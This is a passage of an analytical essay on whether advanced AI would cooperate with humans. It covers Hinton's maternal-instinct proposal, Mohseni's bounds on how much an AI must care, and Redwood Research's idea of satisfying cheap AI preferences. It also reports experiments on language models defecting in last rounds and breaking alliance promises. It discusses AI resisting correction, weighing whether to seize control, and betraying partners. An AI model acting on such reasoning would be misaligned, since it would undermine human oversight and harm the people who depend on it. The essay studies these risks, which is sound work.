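Many philosophers think a theory with this result can't be a theory of justice. Brian Barry objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that people usually think justice matters most when one side is much stronger, which is when Hume and Gauthier say it does not apply. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he added that terms based on relative power are unstable, because a party that grows stronger has a reason to reopen them. He preferred rules that nobody could reasonably reject, whatever their bargaining power.

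Allen Buchanan, in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), contrasted theories on which only contributors have claims of justice with theories that base those claims on facts about the person, such as their needs. In later work on disability, he argued that a person's ability to contribute depends partly on how others have organised society. Someone who can't read may do a full share of the work in a farming village and very little in an office. A society therefore has to justify how it organises its work, and it would also have to justify a decision to build an economy that has no use for people.

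Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) examines three groups that social contract theories serve badly: people with disabilities, people in poorer countries, and animals. She argues that people also cooperate out of compassion and a love of justice. In her view, everyone is entitled to a minimum level of certain capabilities, such as good health and control over their own body, without having to earn it by being useful.

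These are strong objections to Gauthier's account of what people owe one another. They don't give an indifferent AI a motive to cooperate, since it could follow every step of Barry's argument and still not care what anyone could reasonably reject. The critics describe values that developers might want an AI to have, but developers would still have to instill them.

### Hinton's proposal

Hinton wants developers to make AI care about people by giving it something like maternal instincts. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports on a talk Hinton gave in Las Vegas in August 2025. He predicted that any smart AI agent would quickly adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He proposed maternal instincts because he knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. In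 a later talk, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he said developers should stop thinking of superintelligent AI as an executive assistant that submits to people.

The example of a mother and baby fits the problem well, because a baby can't reward or punish its mother, and she could manage without it. But mothers evolved to care for babies who carry their genes, and AI has no such history. Hinton also credited social pressure for mothers' care, as Fanatical Futurist (2025) reports, and acknowledged that it isn't technically clear how to give AI this kind of care.

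A superintelligent AI might also be able to remove the instinct from itself. Hinton expects that most such AIs would not want to, because they wouldn't want people to die. This argument is reasonable for an agent that judges changes to itself by its present goals. If it cares about people now, it can foresee that it would neglect them once it stopped caring. Unfortunately, an AI with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people would resist correction for the same reason.

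### How much an AI would have to care

In the last round of the flour contract, a care parameter (α) of 0.4 was enough to keep an agent honest. If cheating earned the agent 500 instead of 5, α would have to be at least 0.994. The more an agent can gain by defecting, the more it has to care, and a very capable AI might gain a great deal.

Mohseni adds care for people to the earlier model and proves a similar result for an AI that can do without them entirely (θ = 1). The AI's payoff is its own output weighted by 1 − α plus human welfare weighted by α. If it keeps everything, its payoff is (1 − α)κ, where κ is its capability.

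1. Leaving people a share x costs the AI κx of output, with weight 1 − α, and gives people welfare that it values with weight α. The AI comes out ahead only if α times human welfare is greater than (1 − α)κx.
2. People are better off than before AI only if x is above x_h, the share that restores their old welfare, b_H.
3. Each extra unit of resources raises human welfare by less than the one before, so welfare per unit is never higher than b_H/x_h once x is above x_h.
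4. A deal that benefits both sides therefore requires αb_H/x_h > (1 − α)κ.

Rearranging gives a lower bound on care:

**α ≥ κx_h/(κx_h + b_H).**

The bound holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it has to care somewhat more, because it will stop giving as soon as another unit is worth more to it than the welfare that unit would produce. With x_h = 0.2 and b_H = 0.632, the requirements are:

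| Capability κ | Minimum α for any deal | α needed if the AI has nearly all the power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

At κ = 10, the AI gives up 2 units of output to provide 0.632 units of human welfare, so it has to value a unit of welfare about three times as much as a unit of its own output. At κ = 1,000, it gives up 200 units for the same welfare, so it has to value welfare about 316 times as much.

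The required α depends on the units used to measure the AI's output. If the units were a hundred times larger, a κ of 1,000 would become 10, and the same AI would need an α of 0.76 instead of 0.997. Mohseni warns about this and claims only that, once the units are fixed, the required α approaches 1 as capability grows. The amount of care that is enough for today's systems may therefore be too little for later ones.

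The AI also has to care about human welfare itself. Training might instead produce an AI that cares about a measurable stand-in, such as how satisfied people say they are. Suppose α is 0.8, above the 0.76 needed at κ = 10, but only half of that concern is for actual welfare and the other half is for something the AI's decisions don't affect. By Mohseni's formula, the AI then bargains like one with an α of 0.67, and people end up worse off than before AI.

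An AI that still needs people can treat them well with a much lower level of care (α) than the table lists. Mohseni shows that the required α never falls as the AI becomes more independent or gains bargaining power, or as a breakdown harms people more.

### Goals that can be satisfied

The minimum approaches 1 only if the AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni calls goals insatiable if, as the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to people who have just enough to be as well off as before.

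If an AI can instead achieve everything it wants with 70 per cent of the resources, it loses nothing by leaving people 20 per cent, and any care for them at all is enough for it to do so. Similarly, Arnault might hand over the $77 in Yudkowsky's example if he cared even slightly about the person asking.

An AI could also want more forever without being insatiable in Mohseni's sense. Suppose its payoff is the natural logarithm of its output, so that doubling its output is always worth the same to it. Giving up a fifth of its resources then lowers its payoff by about 0.22, whether κ is 10 or 1,000. The α it needs is therefore 0.22/(0.22 + 0.632), or about 0.26, at every level of capability. So it matters a lot whether an AI values each additional unit equally or values it less as it gets richer.

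The bound also stops rising if the resources needed to support people fall as quickly as AI becomes more capable. If resources became a hundred times as productive when used by people while κ rose from 10 to 1,000, x_h would fall from 0.2 to 0.002 and the minimum α would stay at 0.76. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that people's needs could keep falling indefinitely, because they need some land, food and energy however good technology gets.

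#### Being able to correct the AI

People may want more from AI than a comfortable life. If they also want to be able to correct it, Mohseni finds that it has to care about them even if its goals are limited, because correction could stop it from achieving those goals. Let w be the weight people put on control, g the value the AI gets from its goal on a scale from 0 to 1, and ρ the chance that people with full control would correct it. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and no amount of consumption would make up for losing all control, the requirement is

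**α ≥ ρg/(ρg + w).**

With g = 1 and w = 0.5, an AI that people would correct half the time needs an α of at least 0.5, and one that they would always correct needs at least 0.67. The required α rises as oversight becomes more effective, because an AI with its own goal then has more to lose by accepting oversight. It doesn't rise with capability.

Hinton's comparison is weak here because a baby can get its mother's attention but can't correct her ideas about what is good for it. Mohseni cites a different design, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, for a machine that aims only to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are. Russell expects such a machine to let people overrule it.

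#### Giving AI what it wants cheaply

If an AI's unintended preferences are modest, developers could satisfy them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes doing this as long as developers don't catch the AI behaving dangerously and it stays useful and doesn't become more ambitious. For example, an AI might want high scores from whatever grades its work. Developers could give it those scores at almost no expense, without changing the model they use.

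The proposal compares such wants to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger does little harm in a society where people can get food honestly.

To set the payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99 per cent chance of the cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the reward until the AI was roughly indifferent, then pay that amount whenever it appeared to cooperate. An AI that wants only cheap things should then try to seize control only if its chance of success is higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying. Its trust in the developers therefore matters as much as the payment. The threshold is about 89 per cent if the AI is 90 per cent confident, but just under 50 per cent if it is 50 per cent confident.

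This is still instrumental cooperation, but it could be unusually durable because the AI has little left to gain. If cooperating is worth 0.99, defecting successfully is worth 1 and punishment is worth 0, grim trigger sustains cooperation whenever the discount factor δ is at least 0.01.

The AI may also have other motives. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the easy ones, ambition is the main thing left to drive its behaviour, although it would still have a reason to avoid losing what they provide. The proposal is also not meant to work indefinitely, since AIs vastly more powerful than people would still be likely to take control.

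Even finding out what an AI wants may be difficult. When the author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, with $5 more for completing the task. In the other, it rejected both options. The model may have had no such preferences, or it may have thought it wasn't supposed to have any.

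An AI may also doubt that developers will keep their side of a bargain. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* notes that this doubt could be greatest when developers are about to stop relying on the AI's trust, because they would then seem to have less reason to honor the bargain. The developers are then the ones facing a last round, and the AI has to decide whether they care enough, or are honest enough, to honor it anyway.

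## Do agents defect when they know the last round has come?

The four views differ on what an agent will do in the last round when both partners know it is the last. It follows directly from Mohseni's argument that an agent that cooperates only for what it gets in return should defect, because nothing comes afterwards. The case for trade gives the agent no reason to cooperate in that round either, because Thompson's patient ruler spares the subjects for the sake of next year's output, and Salib and Goldstein's main model requires a game with no fixed end. Economists who expect trade to last can still reply that real traders seldom know which deal will be their last.

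If an agent cooperates because of law or reputation, what it does in the last round depends largely on who will find out. The mill's agent should send good flour on the last day if future customers will hear about the delivery, and cheap flour if they won't. Only care or character gives an agent a reason to cooperate in a last round that stays private. An agent that cares enough about a cooperative partner should cooperate, and so should one of Gauthier's constrained maximisers if it recognises its partner as another constrained maximiser.

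Cooperation in a private last round would therefore be evidence for the fourth view. Cooperation in earlier rounds is much harder to interpret, because purely selfish agents can have good reasons to cooperate then, even when they know when the game ends.

### Why selfish agents may cooperate until near the end

The best-known explanation for why players cooperate even when they know which round is last comes from David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson. They showed in 1982 that players can cooperate for most of a long game if they have a little doubt that their partner is selfish.

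Suppose the mill's agent is selfish, the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and n deliveries remain, including today's. The mill's agent thinks there is a chance p that the bakeries' agent is honest, meaning it plays grim trigger. Otherwise the bakeries' agent is selfish too and might defect at any time. Once either agent defects, both defect for the rest of the contract.

1. If the mill's agent cheats today, it gets at most 5 now and 1 in each of the other n − 1 rounds, or n + 4 in total.
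2. If it cooperates and cheats only in the last round, an honest partner lets it collect 3 in n − 1 rounds and then 5. That makes 3n + 2, which is 2n − 2 more than it gets by cheating today.
3. A selfish partner might cheat first. The worst time would be the very next round, because the mill's agent would then get 3, then 0, then 1 in each of the n − 2 rounds after that. That makes n + 1, which is 3 less than it could get by cheating today.

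Cooperating today is better if p(2n − 2) ≥ 3(1 − p), which simplifies to

**p ≥ 3/(2n + 1).**

With three rounds left, p must be at least 43 per cent, but the threshold falls to about 14 per cent with ten left and 1.5 per cent with a hundred. The number of rounds at risk of defection doesn't grow with the length of the contract. If p is 20 per cent, for example, the agent should cooperate whenever at least seven rounds remain, so only the last six are at risk. Kreps and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for partners who might be playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move.

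Even if both agents in this example are selfish, they can cooperate in earlier rounds as long as neither is sure the other is selfish, because each has a reason to maintain that doubt. In the last round, however, a selfish agent does better by defecting, whatever it believes about its partner.

Agents can still cooperate in the last round of a contract if their choices will affect each other after it ends. Suppose each agent can then recommend the other to new customers, and the recommendations are worth 3 to each agent if both give one and nothing otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both to recommend each other, and also for neither to do so. The agents can therefore plan to recommend each other only if the last delivery was honest. An agent that cheated would gain 2 on the delivery but lose the 3 from the recommendations. Benoît and Krishna worked out in 1985 how much cooperation players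 can support in this way.

Abraham Neyman, also in 1985, pointed to limited memory. He modelled players as simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. In a ten-round game against a grim-trigger partner, a machine that cooperates nine times and then defects needs ten states, one to keep track of each round. A machine with nine states can defect in round nine at the latest. It then collects 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30, the same as it would get by cooperating throughout. Defecting only in round ten would bring 32, but that requires a tenth state. This explanation is of little use for most experiments on language models, because the prompt usually gives the round number and the models don't have to count.

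### What people do

People cooperate less when they know the end, though more than backward induction predicts. Pedro Dal Bó tested this in 2005 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Some games had a known length of one, two or four rounds. Others ended at random but lasted equally long on average. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated the experiment with language models and set the two groups side by side:

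| Expected rounds | People, known end | People, random end | Models, known end | Models, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 27% | 21% | 38% |
| 4 | 21% | 38% | 24% | 38% |

In the longer games, the students cooperated at least about twice as often when the end was random. With these payoffs (100, 65, 35 and 10), grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the discount factor (δ), here the chance of another round, is at least 0.54. The random games with two expected rounds had a δ of 0.5, just below that threshold, and those with four had 0.75. The students' cooperation rate was ten percentage points higher in the games with four expected rounds, while the models' was no higher.

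Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel (2018) reanalysed earlier experiments and ran new ones, in which people repeatedly played games of four or eight rounds with changing partners. Subjects came to cooperate up to a certain round and defect after it, and the first defection came earlier as they gained experience. They were learning backward induction a step at a time, often slowly. Affonso (2026) notes in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that cooperation in the last round typically settles between 10 and 20 per cent.

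Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, so they can't show whether cooperation would eventually disappear. Andrew Mao, Lili Dworkin, Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection in a game came earlier and earlier for about a week, and then its timing settled. About 40 per cent of the players were "resilient cooperators", who refused to join the shift towards earlier defection even though it cost them a good deal. In a learning model, a minority of this size could keep cooperation going indefinitely among otherwise selfish players.

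The formula above helps to explain why. With the payoffs used there and 40 per cent of partners honest, a selfish player should cooperate whenever at least four rounds remain, or through round seven of ten. The honest minority makes early cheating unprofitable for the others, even if it persuades none of them to be honest.

### Three patterns among language models

Affonso ran the broadest of these studies on language models, testing 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. The analysis of last rounds uses ten-round cooperation games, mainly versions of the prisoner's dilemma and games in which players can contribute to a common fund. Each prompt gave the rules, the total number of rounds and the full history so far. Neutral letters stood for the two moves, so that words like "defect" would not influence the choice.

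The nine most advanced models played only against fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger, random play and constant defection, with one game for each combination. The other sixteen also played one another. These are the shares of games in which selected models cooperated:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79% | 56% | 57% |
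| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 76% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 66% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 41% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 57% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | under 1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 treated the last round like any other. The number of games in which it cooperated changed by only one out of 72 between rounds nine and ten. Its 57 per cent cooperation rate in round ten understates how often it cooperated with cooperative partners, because some of the programs it played always defected. Over all rounds, it cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and under 5 per cent of the time after its partner had defected. Those two rates would produce 57 per cent cooperation in round ten, without any last-round effect, if about 59 per cent of its partners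 had cooperated in round nine.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through round nine, but in none of them in round ten. Affonso calls this strategic exploitation and compares it with the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described. It was also the most profitable way to play against several of the programs. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. Gemini was wise to wait until the last round because none of these programs defected early to pre-empt it, but it would have had to defect earlier against partners that reasoned as it did.

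GPT-5 Nano defected from the beginning, whatever its partner did. Backward induction recommends this only when each player is certain that the other is selfish. Against grim trigger or tit-for-tat, constant defection would earn 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points. Claude's approach of cooperating in every round would earn 30, and Gemini's approach of defecting only in the last round would earn 32.

The models fit Affonso's categories less neatly than the summary suggests. Anthropic's leading models as a group cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its cooperation roughly in half there. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, behaved much like Gemini 3 Pro. The rates also combine different games, including one about a shared resource in which some restraint is in a player's own interest, so even a purely self-interested player would not score zero in every game. The main contrast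 still holds. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in 61 last rounds, and the gap between it and Claude Opus 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance.

#### Care or reciprocity?

Claude's loyalty does not look like the simple form of care that the parameter α represents. With the standard payoffs, an agent needs an α of at least 0.4 to cooperate with a cooperator in the last round. It needs only 0.2 to cooperate with a defector, because it loses 1 point by doing so and its partner gains 4. A caring agent should therefore be more willing to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, but Claude almost never cooperated with defectors.

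Some of that retaliation came in earlier rounds, where even a caring agent might punish a partner to make it behave better later. Still, the overall pattern is closer to that of Gauthier's constrained maximiser, which keeps its agreements with those who keep theirs, and of the resilient cooperators in Mao and colleagues' experiment. Like a constrained maximiser, such an agent might do little for somebody who can't cooperate at all.

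#### Drift between generations

Affonso's comparison of model generations gives little reason to expect any of these patterns to hold in newer models. Across all cooperation games and rounds, the cooperation rate fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 39 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. It rose in Google's Flash models, from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to about 29 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 57 per cent for Gemini 3.

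Neither company's models moved steadily in one direction, however. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, about twice as often as GPT-5.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 36 per cent of the time, down from 56 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Last-round behaviour can change just as quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost twice as likely as Sonnet 4.5 to cooperate at the end. Developers have since released newer models, and with shifts this large, it is unsafe to assume that those models behave like their predecessors.

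### Agents that do not look ahead

A model might cooperate in the last round because it hasn't worked out what the last round means. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found good evidence of this in Qwen 2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Teo used a public goods game in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so the group gains 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4, and a selfish player therefore contributes nothing. People usually start by contributing about half of their tokens and then gradually give less. Among the 96 people in St Gallen whose data Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, and no combination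 of settings reproduced the human decline.

When the prompt said that the last round had come, the 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. It did give more when the game had no fixed end, though, by between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens compared with games whose end was known. It also adjusted its contribution to what the others gave, about as strongly as people do. Teo concludes that the model recognises the kind of game and retrieves a suitable way to play, without working out what its position in the game implies.

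This is a reason for caution about Claude's result, because a model that reciprocates but never looks ahead would produce the same flat line through round ten. Teo tested only one fairly weak family of models and suggests that larger models may be capable of backward induction. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop supports that suggestion.

#### Unravelling in groups

A model can also defect without looking ahead. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) put five copies of a small open model into a group and had every pair repeatedly play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave the number of rounds, told the agents to maximise their total score and supplied anonymous records of earlier games. Human groups in this position typically cooperate at first and then switch to defection, a little earlier in each new game. Cooperation in the model groups often broke down more haphazardly, with agents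 defecting early or switching back and forth.

The written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B, suggests why. In a related 30-round game, it estimated that its partner was equally likely to cooperate or defect. On that estimate, cooperating would earn 1.5 points on average and defecting would earn 3, so it defected. This calculation is right for a single round but ignores how the partner will respond in the next one. An agent that reasons like this would defect even in a game with no end, so its defections aren't evidence of backward induction. When Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen3-8B that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, it cooperated more and defected later. The same reminder had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

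They also tried to reproduce the effect of resilient cooperators by instructing two of the five agents to be forgiving and not to defect just because the game was about to end. The effect on the other three agents depended on the type of model. In the three models that reason at length before answering, these agents cooperated 9 percentage points more than in groups without resilient cooperators, and first defected 0.6 rounds later. In the two ordinary chat models, they cooperated 10 points less and first defected 1.4 rounds earlier. Loyal partners evidently encouraged the reasoning models to cooperate, but gave the chat models someone to exploit. A firm therefore can't count on a few dependable agents to keep the rest of a group cooperating.

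Jung and colleagues had agents play one-round games with strangers, telling some that future partners would see their choice and others that it would stay anonymous. Making the choice public raised cooperation by about 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 points in the chat models. Reputation can therefore protect partners even when two agents will never meet again, although the effect was modest. When choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a partner with a perfect record than against one with a slightly worse record, which suggests that they took a stranger's trustworthiness as a chance to gain by defecting.

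### Why some models keep cooperating

Affonso takes the Claude models' behaviour as a sign that they value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, against 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. But a model's explanation may not be what caused its choice. Training could easily produce both a habit of cooperating and a habit of talking about fairness without either depending on the other.

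Affonso accepts that the Claude models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. A lack of ability seems less likely, because all 25 models scored fairly similarly on games that test strategic reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop in round ten shows that at least one Anthropic model noticed the ending. Some chat models in Zhu and colleagues' donation game also kept helping despite a known last round. So some models may cooperate at the end because they haven't thought about it, and would stop if something prompted them to think about it.

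Another possible explanation is that the models imitate their training text. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are easy to recognise even when neutral letters replace the usual names. Much of that writing praises tit-for-tat, which won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments and never defects first, even in the last round. A model that had only learned that tit-for-tat wins would play much as Claude did. Gemini 3 Pro's play fits a different textbook lesson, that a rational player defects at the end. Neither model appears to imitate how people actually play, since human cooperation usually declines to 10 or 20 per cent.

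In a familiar kind of deal, it may not matter to an agent's partner whether the agent's loyalty comes from values or from a well-learned habit. But in an unfamiliar situation, a habit tied to a textbook game might not lead the agent to cooperate.

#### How much depends on the wording

Small changes to a prompt can alter cooperation more than the end of the game does. In Zheng and colleagues' table, the models cooperated 16 per cent of the time when told there was one round, and 33 per cent when told the game would continue with probability zero. The two descriptions mean the same thing, and the students treated them that way. Claude 3.5 accounted for much of the difference, going from 37.5 per cent to 100 per cent, apparently just because continuing was mentioned. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones are also sensitive to small changes in wording.

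In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma that they were strategic and wanted to maximise their payoff. They formatted this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table without changing its meaning. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less with the list than with the paragraph. Changing the format shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by only about 1 in DeepSeek V3.2.

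The largest of these shifts exceed the 57-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro in the last round. Affonso gave every model the same wording, so the gap is a real difference in how the two responded to that prompt. But Affonso planned tests with other cover stories and goals and did not run them at scale, so a different prompt might narrow or even reverse the gap.

Experimental errors can produce something that looks like unravelling. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier study of seven models that played 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The first version had compared cooperation with the backward-induction prediction for a game with a known end. That prediction did not apply because the prompts showed the current round but not the total number of rounds.

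The study's software had also recorded empty answers as defections. One model, Kimi K2, often used up its text allowance on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, which the software counted as 1,498 defections in 1,920 moves. Cooperation seemed to decline to 76 per cent when empty answers were included, but without them it started at about 95 per cent and was still at 89 or 90 per cent in the last five rounds. The corrected study is evidence that these models can keep cooperating for 15 rounds when they don't know which round is the last, but it didn't test what they do when they know.

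#### Raising the temptation

A sharper test of motives would vary how much an agent can gain by defecting in the last round. Affonso's four versions of the prisoner's dilemma do this on a small scale, with a temptation payoff T of 4, 5, 6 or 7 against a reward of 3. To cooperate with a cooperator in the last round, an agent needs an α of at least 1 − 3/T, which is 0.25, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.57 for the four versions. An agent with an α of 0.45 should therefore cooperate in the first two versions and defect in the others, whereas one that follows tit-for-tat out of habit should cooperate in all four. The published round-by-round rates combine the versions, so they can't be used to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

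Even the highest of these temptations is only 7 points in a game with no money at stake. Claude's giving up 2 points in the standard game is very weak evidence that it would still cooperate if it could gain far more by defecting.

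## What allies do to one another after they have won

Allies know that beating their common rival will end their alliance, though they may not know when that will happen. Once they have won, they need one another less, and each could gain by taking a partner's share. Two traders at the end of a contract can only cheat each other, but members of a larger alliance can also gang up on one of their own.

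### How winning changes the bargain

In the earlier example, three agents pool their bids for a licence worth 90. Suppose each puts up 20, and no two of them could outbid their rival. All three are then needed to win the licence, but any two can run it without the third.

Game theorists describe this change with the core, the set of divisions that no group of members could improve on by acting alone. Before the auction, a pair acting alone gets nothing, so any split that returns each agent at least its 20 is in the core. After the auction, a pair could take all 90, so a split in the core would have to give every pair at least 90. The three pairs would then need at least 270 in total, which counts each agent twice, so the three shares would have to add up to at least 135. There is only 90 to divide, so the core is empty. If two agents take 45 each, the third can offer one of them 50 to change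 sides and keep 40. The agent left out can then make its own offer.

An agent that foresees this may never join. It gets 45 if it survives the split and nothing if it doesn't, so it should put up its 20 only if it thinks its chance of surviving is at least 44 per cent. If the smallest agent thinks its chance is lower, it stays away and the rival wins the licence. All three agents lose, because an honest three-way split would have left each of them 10 better off.

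### Coalitions held together by fear

The core assumes that a breakaway pair can rely on its own deal. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin assumed instead that no promise about the future is binding. In the simplest version of their model, each member has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the coalition's power can expel the rest for good. Those who remain share the spoils in proportion to their power, so each prefers partners whose combined power is smaller.

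A coalition is self-enforcing if no group of members is both able and willing to expel the rest. A group may be able but unwilling because some of its members expect to be expelled next.

Suppose three members, called Three, Four and Five, have powers of 3, 4 and 5. None has more than half of the total of 12, but any two together do.

1. If Four and Five expel Three, Five then has 5 of the remaining 9 and expels Four.
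2. If Three and Five expel Four, Five expels Three.
3. If Three and Four expel Five, Four expels Three.

In each case the weaker member of the pair ends up with nothing. The pair can't act without that member, so the three stay together.

If a fourth player, Ten, joins with a power of 10, the total rises to 22. Ten is twice as strong as anyone else but has less than half of the total. Nobody can safely side with Ten against the others, because it would have a majority in any smaller group and would expel its partners. Three, Four and Five have a combined power of 12, so they can expel Ten, and they already know they can trust one another afterwards. Ten therefore loses everything, although a player with a power of 13 in its place would have had a majority from the start and ruled alone.

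The same reasoning shows which alliances can form against a rival. Three, Four and Five will combine against Ten because each will be safe after they win. Four and Five could also beat a rival with a power of 8, but Four refuses to join because Five would expel it afterwards.

#### Coalitions of near equals

When the members are nearly but not exactly equal, and a simple majority can expel the rest, the self-enforcing coalitions have 1, 3, 7 or 15 members, and so on, with each size twice the previous one plus one. A group of four is unstable because three of its members have a majority and can trust one another, so they expel the fourth. Groups of five and six shrink to three in the same way. In a group of seven, a majority needs at least four members, and because groups of four, five and six are all unstable, nobody starts an expulsion.

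A stable coalition can therefore become unstable by gaining or losing one member. If one of the seven breaks down, the other six have reason to shrink to three. The result also changes when members have exactly equal power. A pair is then stable because neither member can expel the other, which makes a trio unstable, since any two can safely expel the third.

Making expulsion harder can even hurt the weakest member. Suppose Three, Four and Five, named for their units of power, need more than two thirds of the group's power to expel anyone. Four and Five have 9 of the 12 units, enough to expel Three. Five would then have only 5 of the remaining 9, too little to expel Four. Three loses its protection because Four can help expel it without risking being expelled next.

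The trio is also stable only if its members cannot make binding promises. If Three and Four could bind themselves to share the spoils, they could safely expel Five. Assadi argues that AIs would respect property because each fears being robbed next. That argument has the same structure, and it too depends on the AIs being unable to make binding promises.

### Alliances among learning agents

Before language models played games of this kind, researchers at DeepMind studied alliances among agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. Two of three players can gain at the third's expense, but each may be tempted to cheat its ally or afraid that the ally will cheat. The researchers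 call this an alliance dilemma. They generated 1,000 simple three-player games at random and found that 54 per cent contained one.

One of their games, Matching, shows how hard it can be to start an alliance. Each of three players picks one of two actions, and a player who picks differently from both others loses outright. If the third player always picks the same action, the other two should both pick the opposite one and take half the prize each. The learning agents usually copied the third player instead and got a third each. An agent that switched alone would have lost everything, so the agents found the alliance only if they started very close to it.

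Another game, Gifting, tests whether allies keep an exchange going. Each player starts with five chips and on each turn must give one away or discard it. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins, and tied players share the prize. Two players who swap chips can beat the third and split the prize, but a player who accepts gifts and stops returning them can win outright. Players reasoning by backward induction would discard every chip, and three agents that learned independently soon did so. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one of them with a program that returned every gift, its partner learned to give.

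Binding contracts also solved the problem for the two agents that could sign them. Those two shared the prize, and the third agent, which had no access to contracts, got nothing. Trust between two allies hurt the third player here, as the theory of self-enforcing coalitions predicts.

János Kramár and colleagues, also at DeepMind, studied broken agreements in 2022 using the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate and then submit their moves at the same time, so a player can promise support and attack instead. Agents that could agree on joint moves did better than agents that couldn't. But an agent that broke its agreements whenever another move looked stronger did better still, as long as its partners kept trusting it.

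Kramár and colleagues then gave the partners ways to respond. Refusing further agreements with a cheater reduced what it gained by cheating, and trying to weaken the cheater for the rest of the game reduced that gain far more. A cheating agent tuned to do as well as possible against partners that punished it kept nearly all of its agreements and saved its betrayals for late in the game, when the allies were closest to winning and its victims had less time to retaliate.

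### Language models in games of betrayal

More recent studies put general-purpose language models into similar games without training them to play. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) had models play France against six copies of a smaller model. It tracked whether four of the models playing France kept their promises, over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent, with Qwen3 and Mistral Small in between.

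The rates varied much more between kinds of promise than between models. Models broke promises to stay neutral, which required little sacrifice, between 10 and 30 per cent of the time, and promises to support another player's units or join an attack between 60 and 78 per cent of the time. Some of these failures were probably due to incompetence, because the two AI judges that scored the promises counted a failure to act as a breach, and in the main benchmark the game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. The judges compared each promise with the very next set of orders, so the rates measure reliability from turn to turn and are weak evidence of what allies do after winning.

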